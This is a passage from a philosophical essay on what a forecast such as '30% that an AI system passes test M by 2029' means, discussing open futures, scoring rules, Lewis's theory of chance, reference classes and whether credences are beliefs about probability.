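Todd could develop the complaint about objectivity further than he does. Someone who suspects a coin is biased has credences about the coin as it is now, and statements about its present bias are already true or false. If they think the chance of heads is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, they can average the two to get 50%. The determinist's 50% works the same way, with chances of 100% and 0%. Averaging also works for questions that cover both the past and the future. Suppose Ana is 10% confident that a laboratory has already passed M in secret, and thinks that otherwise the chance of a pass by the deadline is 20%.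 She can give "A system has passed or will pass by the deadline" a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. She can bet with this number, although it does not explain why the English sentences sound as they do.

Todd also argues that views with truth-value gaps fare no better. MacFarlane thinks supervaluationists avoid the clash because they say only that the prediction isn't true when someone makes it, without accepting that it is not the case that there will be a battle. Todd answers that nobody can sensibly be "pretty confident" that the King of France is bald while holding that the statement is neither true nor false because France has no king. He adds that, according to MacFarlane himself, predictions like Cara's break the rule against asserting what isn't true. If what Cara said is very probable, it is odd to be certain that she broke that rule. Todd seems right that avoiding the word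 "false" isn't enough, since Williams's arguments rely only on the premise that P is not true. The King of France is a poor model for a forecast, though, because nobody expects later events to settle whether he is bald.

### Credible but not true

Another reply is that a reasonable degree of belief need not follow a statement's present truth value. Iacona and Iaquinto (2021), in *Credible Futures*, separate truth from "credibility", which is how reasonable it is to believe a statement. Someone who eats breakfast every day can reasonably believe that they will have breakfast tomorrow. If an earthquake destroys the house overnight, the prediction is false, but it was still reasonable. Someone who predicted no breakfast because a hypnotist told them to would have been right without a good reason.

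Iacona and Iaquinto define credibility by assigning each possible history at a given moment a positive weight, so that the weights add up to 1. A statement's credibility is the total weight of the histories on which it holds. Suppose that in December 2026 branch A has weight 0.1, B has 0.2 and C has 0.7. P holds on A and B, so its credibility is 0.3. If March 2028 ends without a pass, A drops out. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 gives P a credibility of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Credibility obeys the laws of probability, and "P or not-P" always has credibility 1.

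The definition also suggests an answer to Williams's argument from logic. For Iacona and Iaquinto, a conclusion follows if it holds on every history where the premises hold. By that test, "P, and P is not yet settled as true" is consistent, because on some histories a system does pass on A and B but nothing has settled this by December 2026. The sentence has the same credibility as P, 0.3, so the step in Williams's argument that forced P down to zero fails.

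This works for supervaluationists, but Todd can't simply adopt it. As Iacona and Iaquinto point out, if "will" means "will in every possible future", a prediction holds either on every history or on none, so its credibility can only be 1 or 0. To use it, an all-false theorist would have to make "every possible future" part of the test for a whole statement's truth instead of part of the meaning of "will".

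Iacona and Iaquinto leave open where the weights come from. They expect credibility to follow objective chance, and connect the two with Lewis's Principal Principle. But their histories are courses of events that are possible given what someone knows, so the weights could also come from the evidence. In that case, the evidence reading of Ana's forecast is still possible, and 30% can be the reasonable number even if P is not true in December 2026.

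### Forecasts as stakes

Bets raise a more practical version of the problem. In Seymour's example, a bookie called Sheila takes a bet that the Colts will win a football game. The Colts win, but Sheila refuses to pay. She says that "The Colts will win" wasn't true when the customer made the bet, so the customer could not have won.

Sheila is obviously mistaken, and someone could make the same mistake without believing that the future is open. Seymour points out that on the opposite view, it is already true when someone buys a losing lottery ticket that they will lose. They still can't complain that the lottery was rigged. A bet can't depend only on what was true when the parties made it.

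Seymour turns for a better account to Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green, who wrote in 1994 that an assertion has consequences for the speaker "no matter how things eventuate". Someone who makes a prediction takes on a stake in how things go. Sheila owes money if the Colts win, and her customer owes money if they lose. Both accept these terms before there is any truth about the result.

A scored forecast fits this account well. When Ana says 30%, she commits to one Brier score if a system passes and another if none does.

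The account explains why Ana has to accept her score, but not why she should choose one stake over another. Some philosophers say that once the event has happened, it will be correct to say the prediction was true all along. Seymour replies that this doesn't help someone who is still deliberating. Ana has to pick a number in December 2026, before anyone can look back from 2030 and tell her which one would have done best.

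### Is the truth at the deadline enough?

A natural answer to Williams is that he measures inaccuracy on the wrong day. Ana is forecasting an event, so her inaccuracy should be measured against the values of *t* at the deadline. By then, either P or not-P will have come true.

The table gives total squared errors for both statements under each standard. The figures for the deadline match the two-sided Brier scores that GJ Open uses.

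| | Ana (0.3 and 0.7) | Ben (0.1 and 0.9) | Credence 0 in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged on the forecast date, if neither statement is true | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Judged at the deadline, if a system has passed | 0.98 | 1.62 | 1 |
| Judged at the deadline, if none has passed | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1 |

The person with two zeros has a perfect score on the forecast date but scores 1 at the deadline, whatever happens. Ana does better at the deadline in either case. We can see that her pair is the better choice without knowing the chance of a pass, or even believing that it has one. Even Todd can accept this, because Ana does better in every possible future, so on his account it is already true that she will do better.

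The result depends on squaring the errors. On Williams's unsquared measure, Ana would score 1.4 or 0.6 against 1 for the zeros, so she would not be sure to beat them. With squared errors, though, for any pair of credences that doesn't add up to 1, there is a pair that does and that scores better whatever happens.

Todd might object that moving the test to the deadline avoids the question. He denies that learning the answer later gives people a reason to wonder today whether something undetermined will happen. He says there will be something to wonder about tomorrow, but there isn't yet. On this view, someone who asks in 2026 whether a system will pass M is looking for a fact that doesn't exist. But Ana doesn't need such a fact to prepare for a score she will get either way. She has a practical reason to care how her credences will score at the deadline, because bets and plans also succeed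 or fail according to what happens.

The deadline standard therefore gives her a good reason not to answer zero twice. It doesn't determine whether she should say 30% or 10%, because neither forecast is sure to do better. To choose between them, she has to decide how much weight each outcome deserves.

### How much this supports the chance reading

The chance of a pass could supply those weights. On the chance reading, Ana's forecast is also already true or false on 1 December 2026, so she doesn't need a fiction about the future or a special kind of credibility. This gives someone who believes in an open future a motive to adopt the chance reading. An Ockhamist lacks that motive because they hold that P already has a truth value, which Ana can be uncertain about in the ordinary way.

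But an open future doesn't require the chance reading. Ana could base her weights on public evidence, such as how fast scores on M have risen, and accept a score at the deadline. Her 30% would then be a credence in P, and she could defend it as the one her evidence supports without claiming that a pass had any objective chance. If AI milestones turn out to have no such chances, there would be no fact for her forecast to match on the chance reading, but outcome scoring would still give her a score.

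## What is the chance of an event at a date, and do AI milestones have one?

On the chance reading, Ana's 30% can be true only if a pass of M had an objective chance on the forecast date. That depends on what chances are and whether events like passing a test have them.

### Why chance has a date

Lewis treats chance as a function of a proposition, a time and a possible world (a complete way things could go). In his labyrinth example, a walker tosses a coin at each fork. The walker's chance of reaching the centre by noon starts at 42% and falls to 26% by 11:30. The 42% depends on the coin, the layout of the labyrinth and the walker's speed. By 11:30 the chance also depends on where the walker is.

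Lewis shows that a later chance comes from updating an earlier one on everything that happened in between, much as a reasonable person updates their credences on new evidence. The earlier chance is therefore an average of the possible later chances, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose that at 11:00 the walker is equally likely to end up in a region where the chance is 26% or one where it is 58%. The chance at 11:00 is then (26% + 58%)/2, or 42%. If the walker later enters the 26% region, the chance at 11:00 was still 42%. Similarly, the chance of a pass could be 30% in December 2026 and 5% a year later, and Ana's forecast would still have been right for its date.

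Once an event is in the past, its chance is 1. Lewis derives this from his Principal Principle, according to which someone who knows an event's chance should have the same credence in it, unless they have evidence that bypasses the chance. He doesn't normally count information about the past as such evidence. If a coin landed heads yesterday and the chance that it did were still 50% today, someone who knew both facts would have to be only 50% confident that it landed heads, despite knowing that it did. That is absurd, so today's chance must be 1. If a system passes M in March 2028, P has chance 1 from then on, and if none has passed by the deadline, P has chance 0 from then on.

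The chance at a date depends on the whole history up to that date, including facts that no forecaster knows. For a coin toss, Lewis includes every detail of the coin, the tosser and anything nearby that might intervene, "no matter how hard it might be to discover". So a secret laboratory's finished system would raise the chance of a pass, while an unnoticed bug in the laboratory's training code or a private decision to cancel the project would lower it.

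Anyone who tries to work out the chance afterwards should use later discoveries only if they are about the history up to the forecast date. If a journalist reveals in 2028 that the winning system already existed in November 2026, that counts. A grader should leave out a good idea that a laboratory stumbled on in 2027, because it was not yet part of that history. Lewis makes the same point about his walker. At 11:00, the news that the chance will have dropped to 26% by 11:30 reveals the walker's bad luck in the first half hour, so it can't help determine the chance at 11:00.

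### Dispositions or patterns?

Lewis thinks a single coin toss has a chance of landing heads whether or not there are other coins like it. He distinguishes chance from frequency because a fair coin has some chance of landing heads much more than half the time. Philosophers disagree about what makes a statement about chance true, and their answers treat one-off events very differently.

Propensity theories treat chances as dispositions in things themselves. Khawaja (2022), in *Rationalizing the Principal Principle for Non-Humean Chance*, describes propensities as intrinsic dispositions to generate events with a particular probability, logically distinct from how often the events occur. On these theories, an event that happens at most once, such as the first pass of M, can still have a chance. The laboratories, chips, staff and budgets of December 2026 could together have a 30% disposition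 to produce a pass by the deadline, even if no similar situation ever occurs again.

It is harder to say what this disposition consists of. Lewis called such things "unHumean whatnots" and couldn't see why knowing about them should affect anyone's expectations. Part of Khawaja's answer is that people who set their expectations by the chances will very probably end up with true beliefs about long-run frequencies. His argument covers repeatable events with the same chance each time, so it gives less reason to do so for a single milestone.

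Humean theories, named after David Hume, reduce chances to patterns in what actually happens. The simplest version equates an event's chance with the actual frequency of events of its kind. Hicks (2016), in *Making Fit Fit*, points out that a fair coin could not then be tossed an odd number of times, because exactly half of the tosses could not be heads. The problem is worse for one-off events, whose chances could only be 1 or 0. If the first pass of M is the only event of its kind, its frequency is either one out of one or none out of one.

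Lewis's more refined version avoids this. Hicks describes it as a competition between "lawbooks", sets of general statements about what happens and with what chance. A lawbook does better the more it implies, the simpler it is, and the closer its chances are to the actual frequencies. The winning lawbook contains the laws of nature and determines the chances. It might put the chance of heads at 0.5 even if the actual frequency is 0.4999999, because 0.5 is simpler.

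On this account, an event that happens only once can have a chance between 0 and 1 if a general law covers it. Even if only one atom of some isotope ever existed, a law relating the structure of atomic nuclei to their decay could give that atom a chance of decaying within the year. A pass of M would have such a chance only if a general law covered laboratories and tests.

In Humean theories, the pattern that fixes the chances includes the future, which has an awkward consequence for dated forecasts. Hicks imagines a coin that people will toss exactly 400 times. If its chance of heads is 0.5, the chance of 400 heads is tiny (about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹) but not zero. If all 400 tosses did land heads, the pattern would be so lopsided that 0.5 would never have been the chance. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis took this kind of problem to show that the overall pattern can't fix the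 chances. He and other Humeans later amended the Principal Principle instead.

Someone who believes in an open future may adopt the chance reading so that Ana's claim is already true or false on 1 December 2026. But if the chance on that day depends partly on later events, "the chance is 30%" might not be settled on that day either. The dependence exists in principle, though it may be slight, since a few years of AI research would hardly alter the best summary of all of history.

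Propensity theorists avoid the problem. It also doesn't arise on a variant that Lewis considered, in which the history up to a date fixes the chances by itself. On that variant, the chance of a pass would be the credence any perfectly reasonable person would have if they knew the entire past. Lewis found it hard to believe that reasonable people have so little leeway in their credences.

### If physics is deterministic

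In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the complete history up to now allow only one future. Schaffer argues in *Deterministic Chance?* that every chance in such a world is 0 or 1. Glynn (2010) disagrees in *Deterministic Chance*, which sets out three of Schaffer's arguments.

One argument against chances between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world relies on the link between chance and credence. Someone who knew the laws and the whole past of such a world could deduce whether a system will pass M, so their credence would be 1 or 0. Since Lewis allows knowledge of the laws and the past as evidence, the Principal Principle requires the chance to be 1 or 0 too. Another argument is that an event with a chance above 0 must be possible given the past and the laws. If a pass is not going to happen in a deterministic world, it isn't possible in this sense, so its chance is 0. Schaffer also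 holds that chances have to follow from the laws together with history, and thinks deterministic laws can't yield anything between 0 and 1.

If Schaffer is right and physics is deterministic, chance scoring becomes pointless. On his view, as *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* explains, the chance that a coin lands heads is 1 if it actually does and 0 if it doesn't. Write *c* for the chance of a pass on the forecast date. Then *c* = *x*, where *x* is the outcome, and

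(*f* − *c*)² = (*f* − *x*)²

for every forecast *f*. Ana and Ben would each get the same score under either method. On the chance reading, anyone who gave a probability strictly between 0 and 1 would also have made a false statement, however good their evidence was.

Physics may not be deterministic. Glynn notes that its fundamental laws are probabilistic on standard interpretations of quantum mechanics. Lewis thought that chance processes affect even coin tosses, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance. Microscopic chance events might have many more opportunities to affect the result of three years of AI research than that of a coin toss. But the resulting chance of a pass would depend on the state of an enormous number of particles, and nobody could calculate it. It might also be very close to 0 or 1, if large-scale facts about laboratories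 and budgets nearly determine the result.

### Chances at a higher level

Biologists use probabilities without first asking whether physics is deterministic. In Glynn's example, a breeder crosses two pea plants that each carry one gene for round peas, one for wrinkled, one for yellow and one for green. Round and yellow are dominant, so the offspring has a 3/4 chance of round peas and a 1/4 chance of green ones. Under Mendel's laws, the two traits are inherited independently, so the chance of peas that are both round and green is 3/16.

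If physics is deterministic, the exact state of every particle at the time of crossing also fixes the result, and the chance is 0 or 1. Glynn avoids the contradiction by giving chance a level as well as a date. The walker's chance can be 42% at 11:00 and 26% at 11:30 without contradiction because these are chances at different times. Similarly, he argues, the chance of the result can be 0.1875 at the level of genetics and 1 at the level of particles.

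In *Emergent Chance*, List and Pivato (2015) show how the future can be open at one level of detail and closed at another. They model a system with five possible histories, in which the state at each of 25 steps is a real number. At this level of detail, no two histories share a past, so each past has only one future. When they round the states to the nearest whole number, all five histories are identical up to the ninth step and diverge afterwards, so a single past has several possible futures.

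List and Pivato offer a test for whether the probabilities that result from rounding the numbers measure only ignorance. The test is whether someone's probability for the event would go to 0 or 1 if they learned the complete history so far at the chosen level. Halfway through watching an old recording of a football match, a fan might give their team a 2/3 probability of winning. Knowing the full history of football would remove that uncertainty, so it was only ignorance. But a fan who knew all of that history still wouldn't know who will win tomorrow's match. Knowing the positions of all the particles might settle it, but List and Pivato regard it as a category mistake to use them when assessing chances at the level of football.

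Schaffer rejects higher-level chances and says that such probabilities merely reflect what people don't know. According to Glynn, Schaffer also argues that in a deterministic world, Lewis's contest between lawbooks rules them out. A lawbook containing the fundamental laws and the exact initial state of the universe would imply every detail of history, so probabilistic laws would add nothing. Glynn answers that such a lawbook would imply where each particle goes without stating what happens in general when breeders cross plants of a certain kind. It is also unclear how much complexity the exact initial state adds, since it might count as one more statement or as an infinitely long one.

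Emery, in *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation*, thinks that philosophers have put the burden of proof on the wrong side, and that the default view should be that chance is compatible with deterministic laws. For forecasting, at least, Glynn's case seems strong where there is a law like Mendel's. The 3/16 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and Mendel tested his ratios on about 29,000 plants. Even if Schaffer wants to reserve the word "chance" for something else, a breeder's forecast can still be right or wrong about the 3/16.

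### Does a pass of test M have a chance?

Even if the future of AI is open at the level of laboratories and tests, it doesn't follow that a pass of M has a chance. In List and Pivato's framework, the possible histories show only what could happen, and probabilities require additional laws. A system might pass in 2028, in 2029 or not until 2031, without any fact about how probable each is.

Glynn defines an event's chance at a level as the probability that the laws of that level imply, given the history so far. Genetics has suitable laws, but nobody has found one that takes the state of the AI industry in December 2026 and yields the probability of a pass by the end of 2029. The trend in scores on M is a weak basis for such a law, even though Glynn counts the models of economists and meteorologists as containing probabilistic laws. The scores cover only a few years of one test, and curves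 that fit them equally well can give very different probabilities for 2029.

Glynn describes another way to get a definite chance, proposed by the philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer. It combines deterministic laws with the assumptions that the universe began in a state of low entropy, meaning a highly ordered one, and that probability is distributed uniformly over the exact states compatible with that. Taken literally, the proposal gives every later event, including a pass of M by 2029, a probability conditional on the large-scale history up to December 2026. There would then be a correct value for Ana's forecast, but no grader could ever compute it.

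Glynn's solution also makes the chance reading more demanding, because Ana has to specify a level as well as a date. The chance could be 25% given the plans, staff and equipment of the laboratories, and 60% given the brain states of the people who run them. It isn't obvious which she should estimate. She can't choose the level of public information, because a level doesn't depend on what people know. A finished system in a secret laboratory is as much a large-scale fact as a published one, so it affects the chance at the level of laboratories.

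Many AI milestones depend heavily on human decisions. Someone has to pay to train a system that can pass M, and someone has to submit it. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* treats human choice as a higher-level phenomenon, as real as the weather or the economy. List holds a similar view of free will, but Gebharter (2020) argues against him in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?* that deterministic physics would make it impossible for people to choose otherwise than they do. If so, a board that submits its system could not have decided otherwise. But even if the board could choose either option, that wouldn't supply a probability that it will submit. Some decisions may also respond to forecasts, which makes the probability even harder to determine.

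Unclear criteria cause a different problem. Lewis takes chances to belong to propositions, and a loosely worded milestone could express several. Suppose M's rules leave open whether a system may search the web during the test. The chance of a pass might be 40% with web search and 15% without. Until someone settles the rules, passing has no single chance. Test M at least has a clear pass mark, but many people forecast the arrival of "human-level AI", which is defined much less clearly.

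### The objection from lack of precedent

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure with "P(doom)", people's estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. These range from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen, through 10–20% for the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, to 95–100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the danger. Anyone could check Graunt's figure against the records. The essay argues that P(doom) allows no comparable check because human extinction has no reference class, that is, no set of similar events from which to calculate a ratio.

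The essay cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, so forecasters still face it if they call their number a personal degree of belief. Before giving a probability to a one-off event, people have to decide what kind of event it is. Extinction through AI could be a case of new technology going wrong, a species-level catastrophe or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description leads to a different number, and the essay finds no principled way to choose between them.

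Test M raises the same difficulty. Take some invented records of earlier AI tests:

| Class of earlier tests | Passed within about three years |
|---|---|
| All public tests of AI systems | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Tests designed to defeat current methods | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Tests on which the best system was already close to the pass mark | 9 of 10 (90%) |

M could belong to all three classes. Ana might average the figures or look for a narrower class, but a class narrow enough to match M in every respect would contain only M.

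In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments using such numbers, which they describe as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". According to Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, they reject using forecasts of long-run, unique or rare events to guide policy unless the systems involved are "purely physical".

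Physical systems are an important exception. Astronomers could use measurements of a newly discovered asteroid's orbit to estimate the probability that it will hit the Earth, even if no asteroid of that size had ever done so. A lack of precedent therefore doesn't rule out a definite probability. Astronomers have a well-tested model that connects present measurements with the event, but AI forecasters do not.

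Wide disagreement among forecasters doesn't prove that there is no correct probability. The Cosmos Institute essay describes hypothetical cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the probability of heart failure anywhere between 0.1% and 99%. Most people would conclude that some of these doctors were badly wrong, rather than that the patient had no particular risk.

How much the missing reference class matters depends on the theory of chance. Someone who identifies chance with frequency can't state the chance of a one-off event without choosing a class. A propensity theorist can say that the event has a chance regardless of the class chosen, and that the choice matters only for estimating it. For Glynn, though, a higher-level chance exists only where laws imply it. If AI progress follows no such laws, no higher-level chance exists for forecasters to estimate.

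The essay's objection that events can't show a P(doom) to be wrong applies less to M, because people will know by the end of 2029 whether a system has passed. The essay approves of researchers who bet on scaling laws, which are regularities in how AI performance improves with more computing power and data, because those bets could fail. It accepts forecasts of when AI would reach given levels of ability for the same reason. A forecast about M is much closer to these bets than to a forecast of extinction.

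### Credences where no chance is known

People often need a probability before they know the chance, and Lewis shows how they can get one. He imagines someone who is 27% confident that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62

although they are certain that the chance is not 62%.

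Ana could have reached her 30% in the same way. Suppose she is 10% confident that a laboratory already has a finished system, which would put the chance of a pass at 95%. She is 50% confident that the industry is on a good path, which would put it at 35%, and 40% confident that current methods are nearly exhausted, which would put it at 7.5%. Her credence in a pass is then 0.095 + 0.175 + 0.03 = 0.30. She can bet on that credence, plan around it and be scored on it without claiming to know the chance.

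This method still assumes that M has a chance, whatever its value. The fan with the recorded match doesn't need that assumption. The result is already settled, so the chance of a win is 0 or 1, but 2/3 can be a sensible credence for someone who has seen only the first half. Someone who thinks there is no such thing as the chance of M can likewise weigh the records of similar tests, recent scores and the laboratories' announcements. Two reasonable people may weigh this evidence differently without either being mistaken about a chance.

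*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends probabilities for these kinds of events as useful in general and potentially for policy. One reason, according to a summary posted with the paper, is that numerical forecasts let people track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. They can also supplement scenarios and verbal predictions. The Cosmos Institute essay concedes that subjective probabilities help people think when good data are lacking.

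The podcast notes for Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) go further and accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how people should revise their credences in light of evidence. The accusation seems hasty. A credence can obey every rule of probability and still rest on very little evidence, and a government that sees only "30%" can't tell whether it came from something like Mendel's laws or from a guess about laboratories. So Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about policy still stands, though it gives Ana no reason to stop forecasting.

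## Does saying "30%" mean believing that the chance is 30%?

Suppose that a pass of test M did have a chance on 1 December 2026. Ana doesn't know what that chance was, so the chance reading of her forecast needs some connection between it and the number she gave. The usual starting point is Lewis's Principal Principle.

### From chance to credence

Take a proposition *A*, such as that an AI system passes M by 31 December 2029. Let *X* be the proposition that the chance of *A* at time *t* is *x*, and let *E* be any other evidence that is compatible with *X* and admissible at *t*. Let *C* be a reasonable initial credence function, meaning a set of credences that a reasonable person could start with before learning anything. According to Lewis,

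*C*(*A* | *X* and *E*) = *x*

Someone who is certain that the chance of a pass is 20% should be 20% confident of a pass, whatever other admissible evidence they have.

Lewis doesn't define "admissible", but he explains that admissible evidence affects someone's credence in an event only by affecting their credences about its chance. In his example, you are certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon. You then learn that its centre of mass is off-centre and that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. This should make you doubt that the coin is fair. But if you stay certain that the chance is 50%, your credence in heads should stay at 50% too, because the evidence can affect it only by changing your credences about the chance.

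In the afternoon, a reliable witness tells you the coin fell heads. Your credence should now be close to 100%, although you still think the chance just before noon was 50%. The witness's report bears directly on the result, so it was inadmissible at noon. Similarly, a grader in 2030 can be certain that a system passed M and still think that in December 2026 the chance of a pass was only 20%.

*Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence*, the philosophical paper that identifies chances with warranted credences, uses a medical example to cast doubt on the idea of admissibility. In the example, your chance of surviving an operation is 95%, but only 50% if you are disposed to react badly to one of the drugs. You learn that you have this disposition. This fact is about the past and present, so it looks admissible, and the Principal Principle then seems to require a credence of 95% when 50% is clearly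 right. Lewis has a good answer. On his account, the chance depends on every present detail of the patient, including the disposition, so it was never 95% for this patient. That figure is better understood as an average over patients with and without the disposition.

Ana doesn't know the chance of a pass, but the principle also explains why she can reach a credence by averaging over the possible chances. For each possible value *x*, let *X*ₓ be the proposition that the chance is *x*. By the ordinary laws of probability, her credence in *A* is an average of her credences in *A* given each *X*ₓ, weighted by how confident she is of each. By the Principal Principle, her credence in *A* given *X*ₓ is just *x*. So

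*C*(*A* | *E*) = Σ *C*(*X*ₓ | *E*) × *C*(*A* | *X*ₓ and *E*) = Σ *C*(*X*ₓ | *E*) × *x*

The sum on the right is the expected chance. As a working rule, then, a forecaster's credence should equal the average of the chances they consider possible, weighted by their confidence in each.

The Principal Principle doesn't require credences to match the actual chance. Lewis warns against reading it that way, because people would then have to be 50% confident of heads whenever a coin was fair, whether or not they thought so. If a laboratory secretly has a finished system and the chance of a pass is 95%, Ana can still be following the principle when she says 30%.

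### Certain that the chance is not 30%

Suppose Ana thinks that everything depends on whether current methods are good enough for M. She is 50% sure that they are, which would make the chance of a pass 58%. She is 50% sure that they are not, which would make it 2%. Her credence should therefore be

0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.30

So she says 30%. But she is certain that the chance is not 30%, because she thinks it is either 58% or 2%. If her forecast means "the chance is 30%", she believes her own forecast is false. Yet she hasn't made a mistake, since she reached 30% by applying the Principal Principle.

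Ana could try to make a true claim about the chance by picking 58% or 2%, but that would make her a worse forecaster. If she were 51% sure that current methods suffice, 58% would be her best guess at the exact chance. Someone who acted on that figure would pay up to 58 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a system passes, although by Ana's own estimate the ticket is worth about 31 cents.

Ana's 30% makes more sense as an estimate of the chance. An estimate can be good even if the person making it knows it isn't exactly right. The average roll of a die is 3.5, but someone who uses that number to plan for a roll doesn't believe the die will show 3.5. A defender of the chance reading can therefore say that Ana is estimating the chance, but not that she believes it is 30%.

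Another forecaster, Dan, might be certain that the chance is exactly 30%. He and Ana give the same number and should accept the same bets on M. Suppose researchers prove the next day that current methods suffice. Ana should move to 58%, while Dan, if he is still certain about the chance, should stay at 30%. Lewis calls a credence like Dan's resilient. You can't tell from the number 30% alone whether a forecaster's credence is resilient.

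*Belief about Probability* (Buchanan and Dogramaci 2024) gives a simpler example of the gap between credence and chance. You know that someone has tossed a fair coin to choose between a double-headed and a double-tailed coin for a second toss, but you don't know which coin they got. The objective chance that the second toss lands heads is either 0 or 1, but it is common sense that the probability is 50%, and people would naturally call this "a 50% chance". Buchanan and Dogramaci point out that in ordinary English "chance" is another word for "probability". So even a forecaster who says "there is a 30% chance" need not be saying anything about objective chance.

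### Is a credence a belief about probability at all?

Ana's 30% might still be a belief about a probability of some other kind. Philosophers disagree about what the number represents. On the traditional view, it is the strength of Ana's attitude to the plain statement that a system will pass. On the rival view, she has an ordinary belief and the number is part of what she believes.

The most common objection to the rival view, as Lennertz (2025) explains in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, is that no kind of probability fits as the subject of the belief. His example is a woman who is 50% confident that a package has arrived. She can't believe that the objective chance is 50%, because she knows the delivery is in the past and its chance is now 0 or 1. She isn't thinking about a frequency, since there is no obvious series of deliveries for her to count. Nor is she thinking about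 her own credence, because her thought is about the package and not her mind, and defining a credence as a belief about that same credence would be circular.

Lennertz finds these points convincing but thinks they don't apply to evidential probability. He defends the view that every credence is a thought about how strongly a body of evidence supports something. Buchanan and Dogramaci defend a similar view, partly by appeal to assertion. Someone who says "It will probably rain" fully asserts that rain is probable, rather than asserting to a lesser degree that it will rain. If people believe what they assert, the probability must be part of what they believe. This argument fits a published forecast well, but it fits less well if Ana has only typed 30 into a box on a website, because she may not have asserted anything.

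Their view also offers a simple explanation of why credences should obey the laws of probability. It is irrational to be more confident of rain than of "rain or snow", and on their view this is because the two beliefs contradict each other. Lennertz reports the objection that this explanation assumes the everyday idea of probability has the structure of the mathematical one, but he leaves the issue open.

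Sarah Moss, another philosopher, agrees that credences are beliefs whose content includes a probability, but denies that they are beliefs about chance or evidence. On her theory, the content of such a belief is a set of "probability spaces", which are mathematical objects that assign probabilities to possibilities. The content of Ana's belief would be the set of all probability spaces that assign 0.3 to a pass. Moss also argues that credences can be knowledge. She argues against the evidential view with an example of two demigods who have all the same evidence and agree on which credences it supports, but still have different credences about rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that the example begs the question, because on their view a demigod who thinks rain is likely believes something that the other doesn't.

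Moss's theory doesn't help a grader much. As Buchanan and Dogramaci describe it, she can explain when the belief that rain is likely is true only by saying that it is true if and only if rain is likely. Similarly, Ana's belief is true if and only if a pass is 30% probable, which gives the grader nothing further to check.

Another objection is that confidence doesn't seem to require beliefs about probability, since young children and animals can apparently be more or less confident of things without having a concept of probability, let alone of evidence. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that evidence can determine whether a belief about probability is true even if the belief isn't about evidence. Similarly, if two children in different time zones each believe that it is noon, time zones determine which of them is right, even if neither has heard of time zones. Buchanan and Dogramaci accept that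 having a credence requires some concept of probability, and they think this requirement is about as demanding as it should be. The requirement is a problem for their view if animals have credences, but not for a theory of published forecasts.

Conditional forecasts raise a more technical difficulty. Ana might say that a pass is 50% likely if laboratories double their spending. She can't mean that the whole "if" statement is 50% likely. Lewis proved that if the probability of "if *p*, then *q*" always equalled the probability of *q* given *p*, both would equal the probability of *q* alone. Dark clouds would then make no difference to the probability of rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci suggest that Ana supposes that spending doubles and, under that supposition, believes that a pass is 50% probable. Most forecasters would probably describe their conditional forecasts the same way.

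### Uncertainty about what the evidence supports

Just as Ana can be unsure of the chance, she can be unsure what her evidence supports. Suppose she has read everything published about M but finds it hard to interpret. She is 50% sure that the evidence supports a probability of 50%, and 50% sure that it supports only 10%. The average is again 30%, and again she is certain that 30% is wrong, this time as the probability her evidence supports. The evidence reading therefore seems to face the same counterexample as the chance reading.

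Lennertz calls this the Inscrutable Evidence Argument and gives a purer version of it. The woman knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2⁸²⁵⁸⁹⁹³³ − 1 is 1 or 3. She knows that the last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't worked it out. Her evidence settles the matter completely, so she knows that it supports either 0% or 100%. It still seems reasonable for her to be 50% confident. (The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, and the exponent leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The power therefore ends in 2 and the prime in 1, so the package has arrived.)

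Buchanan and Dogramaci discuss a meteorologist whose data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but who has taken a drug that disrupts her ability to read them. She settles on 50%. They reply that her evidence includes her knowledge of the drug as well as the weather data, and that 50% may be the correct probability given everything she knows. Similarly, Ana's evidence includes her difficulty reading the record. This reply works well when the uncertainty comes from a fact about the forecaster. It is less convincing for the prime number, because the woman's evidence entails that the last digit is 1, however good or bad her arithmetic is.

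Lennertz's own solution is to distinguish belief from acceptance. People can accept something for a particular purpose without thinking it true, as when someone uses Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land. In another example, a diner works out the tip several times and keeps getting $45 or $55. Her parking is about to run out, so she accepts $50 and divides it by five, though she is sure it's wrong. Similarly, the woman accepts that her package is 50% likely to have arrived and acts on that without believing it. Lennertz leans towards saying that this kind of acceptance isn't a credence, but he leaves the question open.

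This describes what many forecasters do, but it weakens the claim that a forecast states what the evidence supports. If Ana accepts 30% as a figure to work with, she hasn't claimed that it is correct. A defender of the chance reading could use the same distinction to say that Ana accepts a chance of 30% while believing that the chance is really either 58% or 2%. The evidence reading therefore has no advantage here, and on both readings her number is best understood as an estimate.

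### Whose evidence counts?

The evidence reading does have an advantage when facts are hidden, since on that reading a secret system in a laboratory doesn't make Ana's 30% wrong. But it raises the question of whose evidence counts, and Buchanan and Dogramaci's answer doesn't suit a grader.

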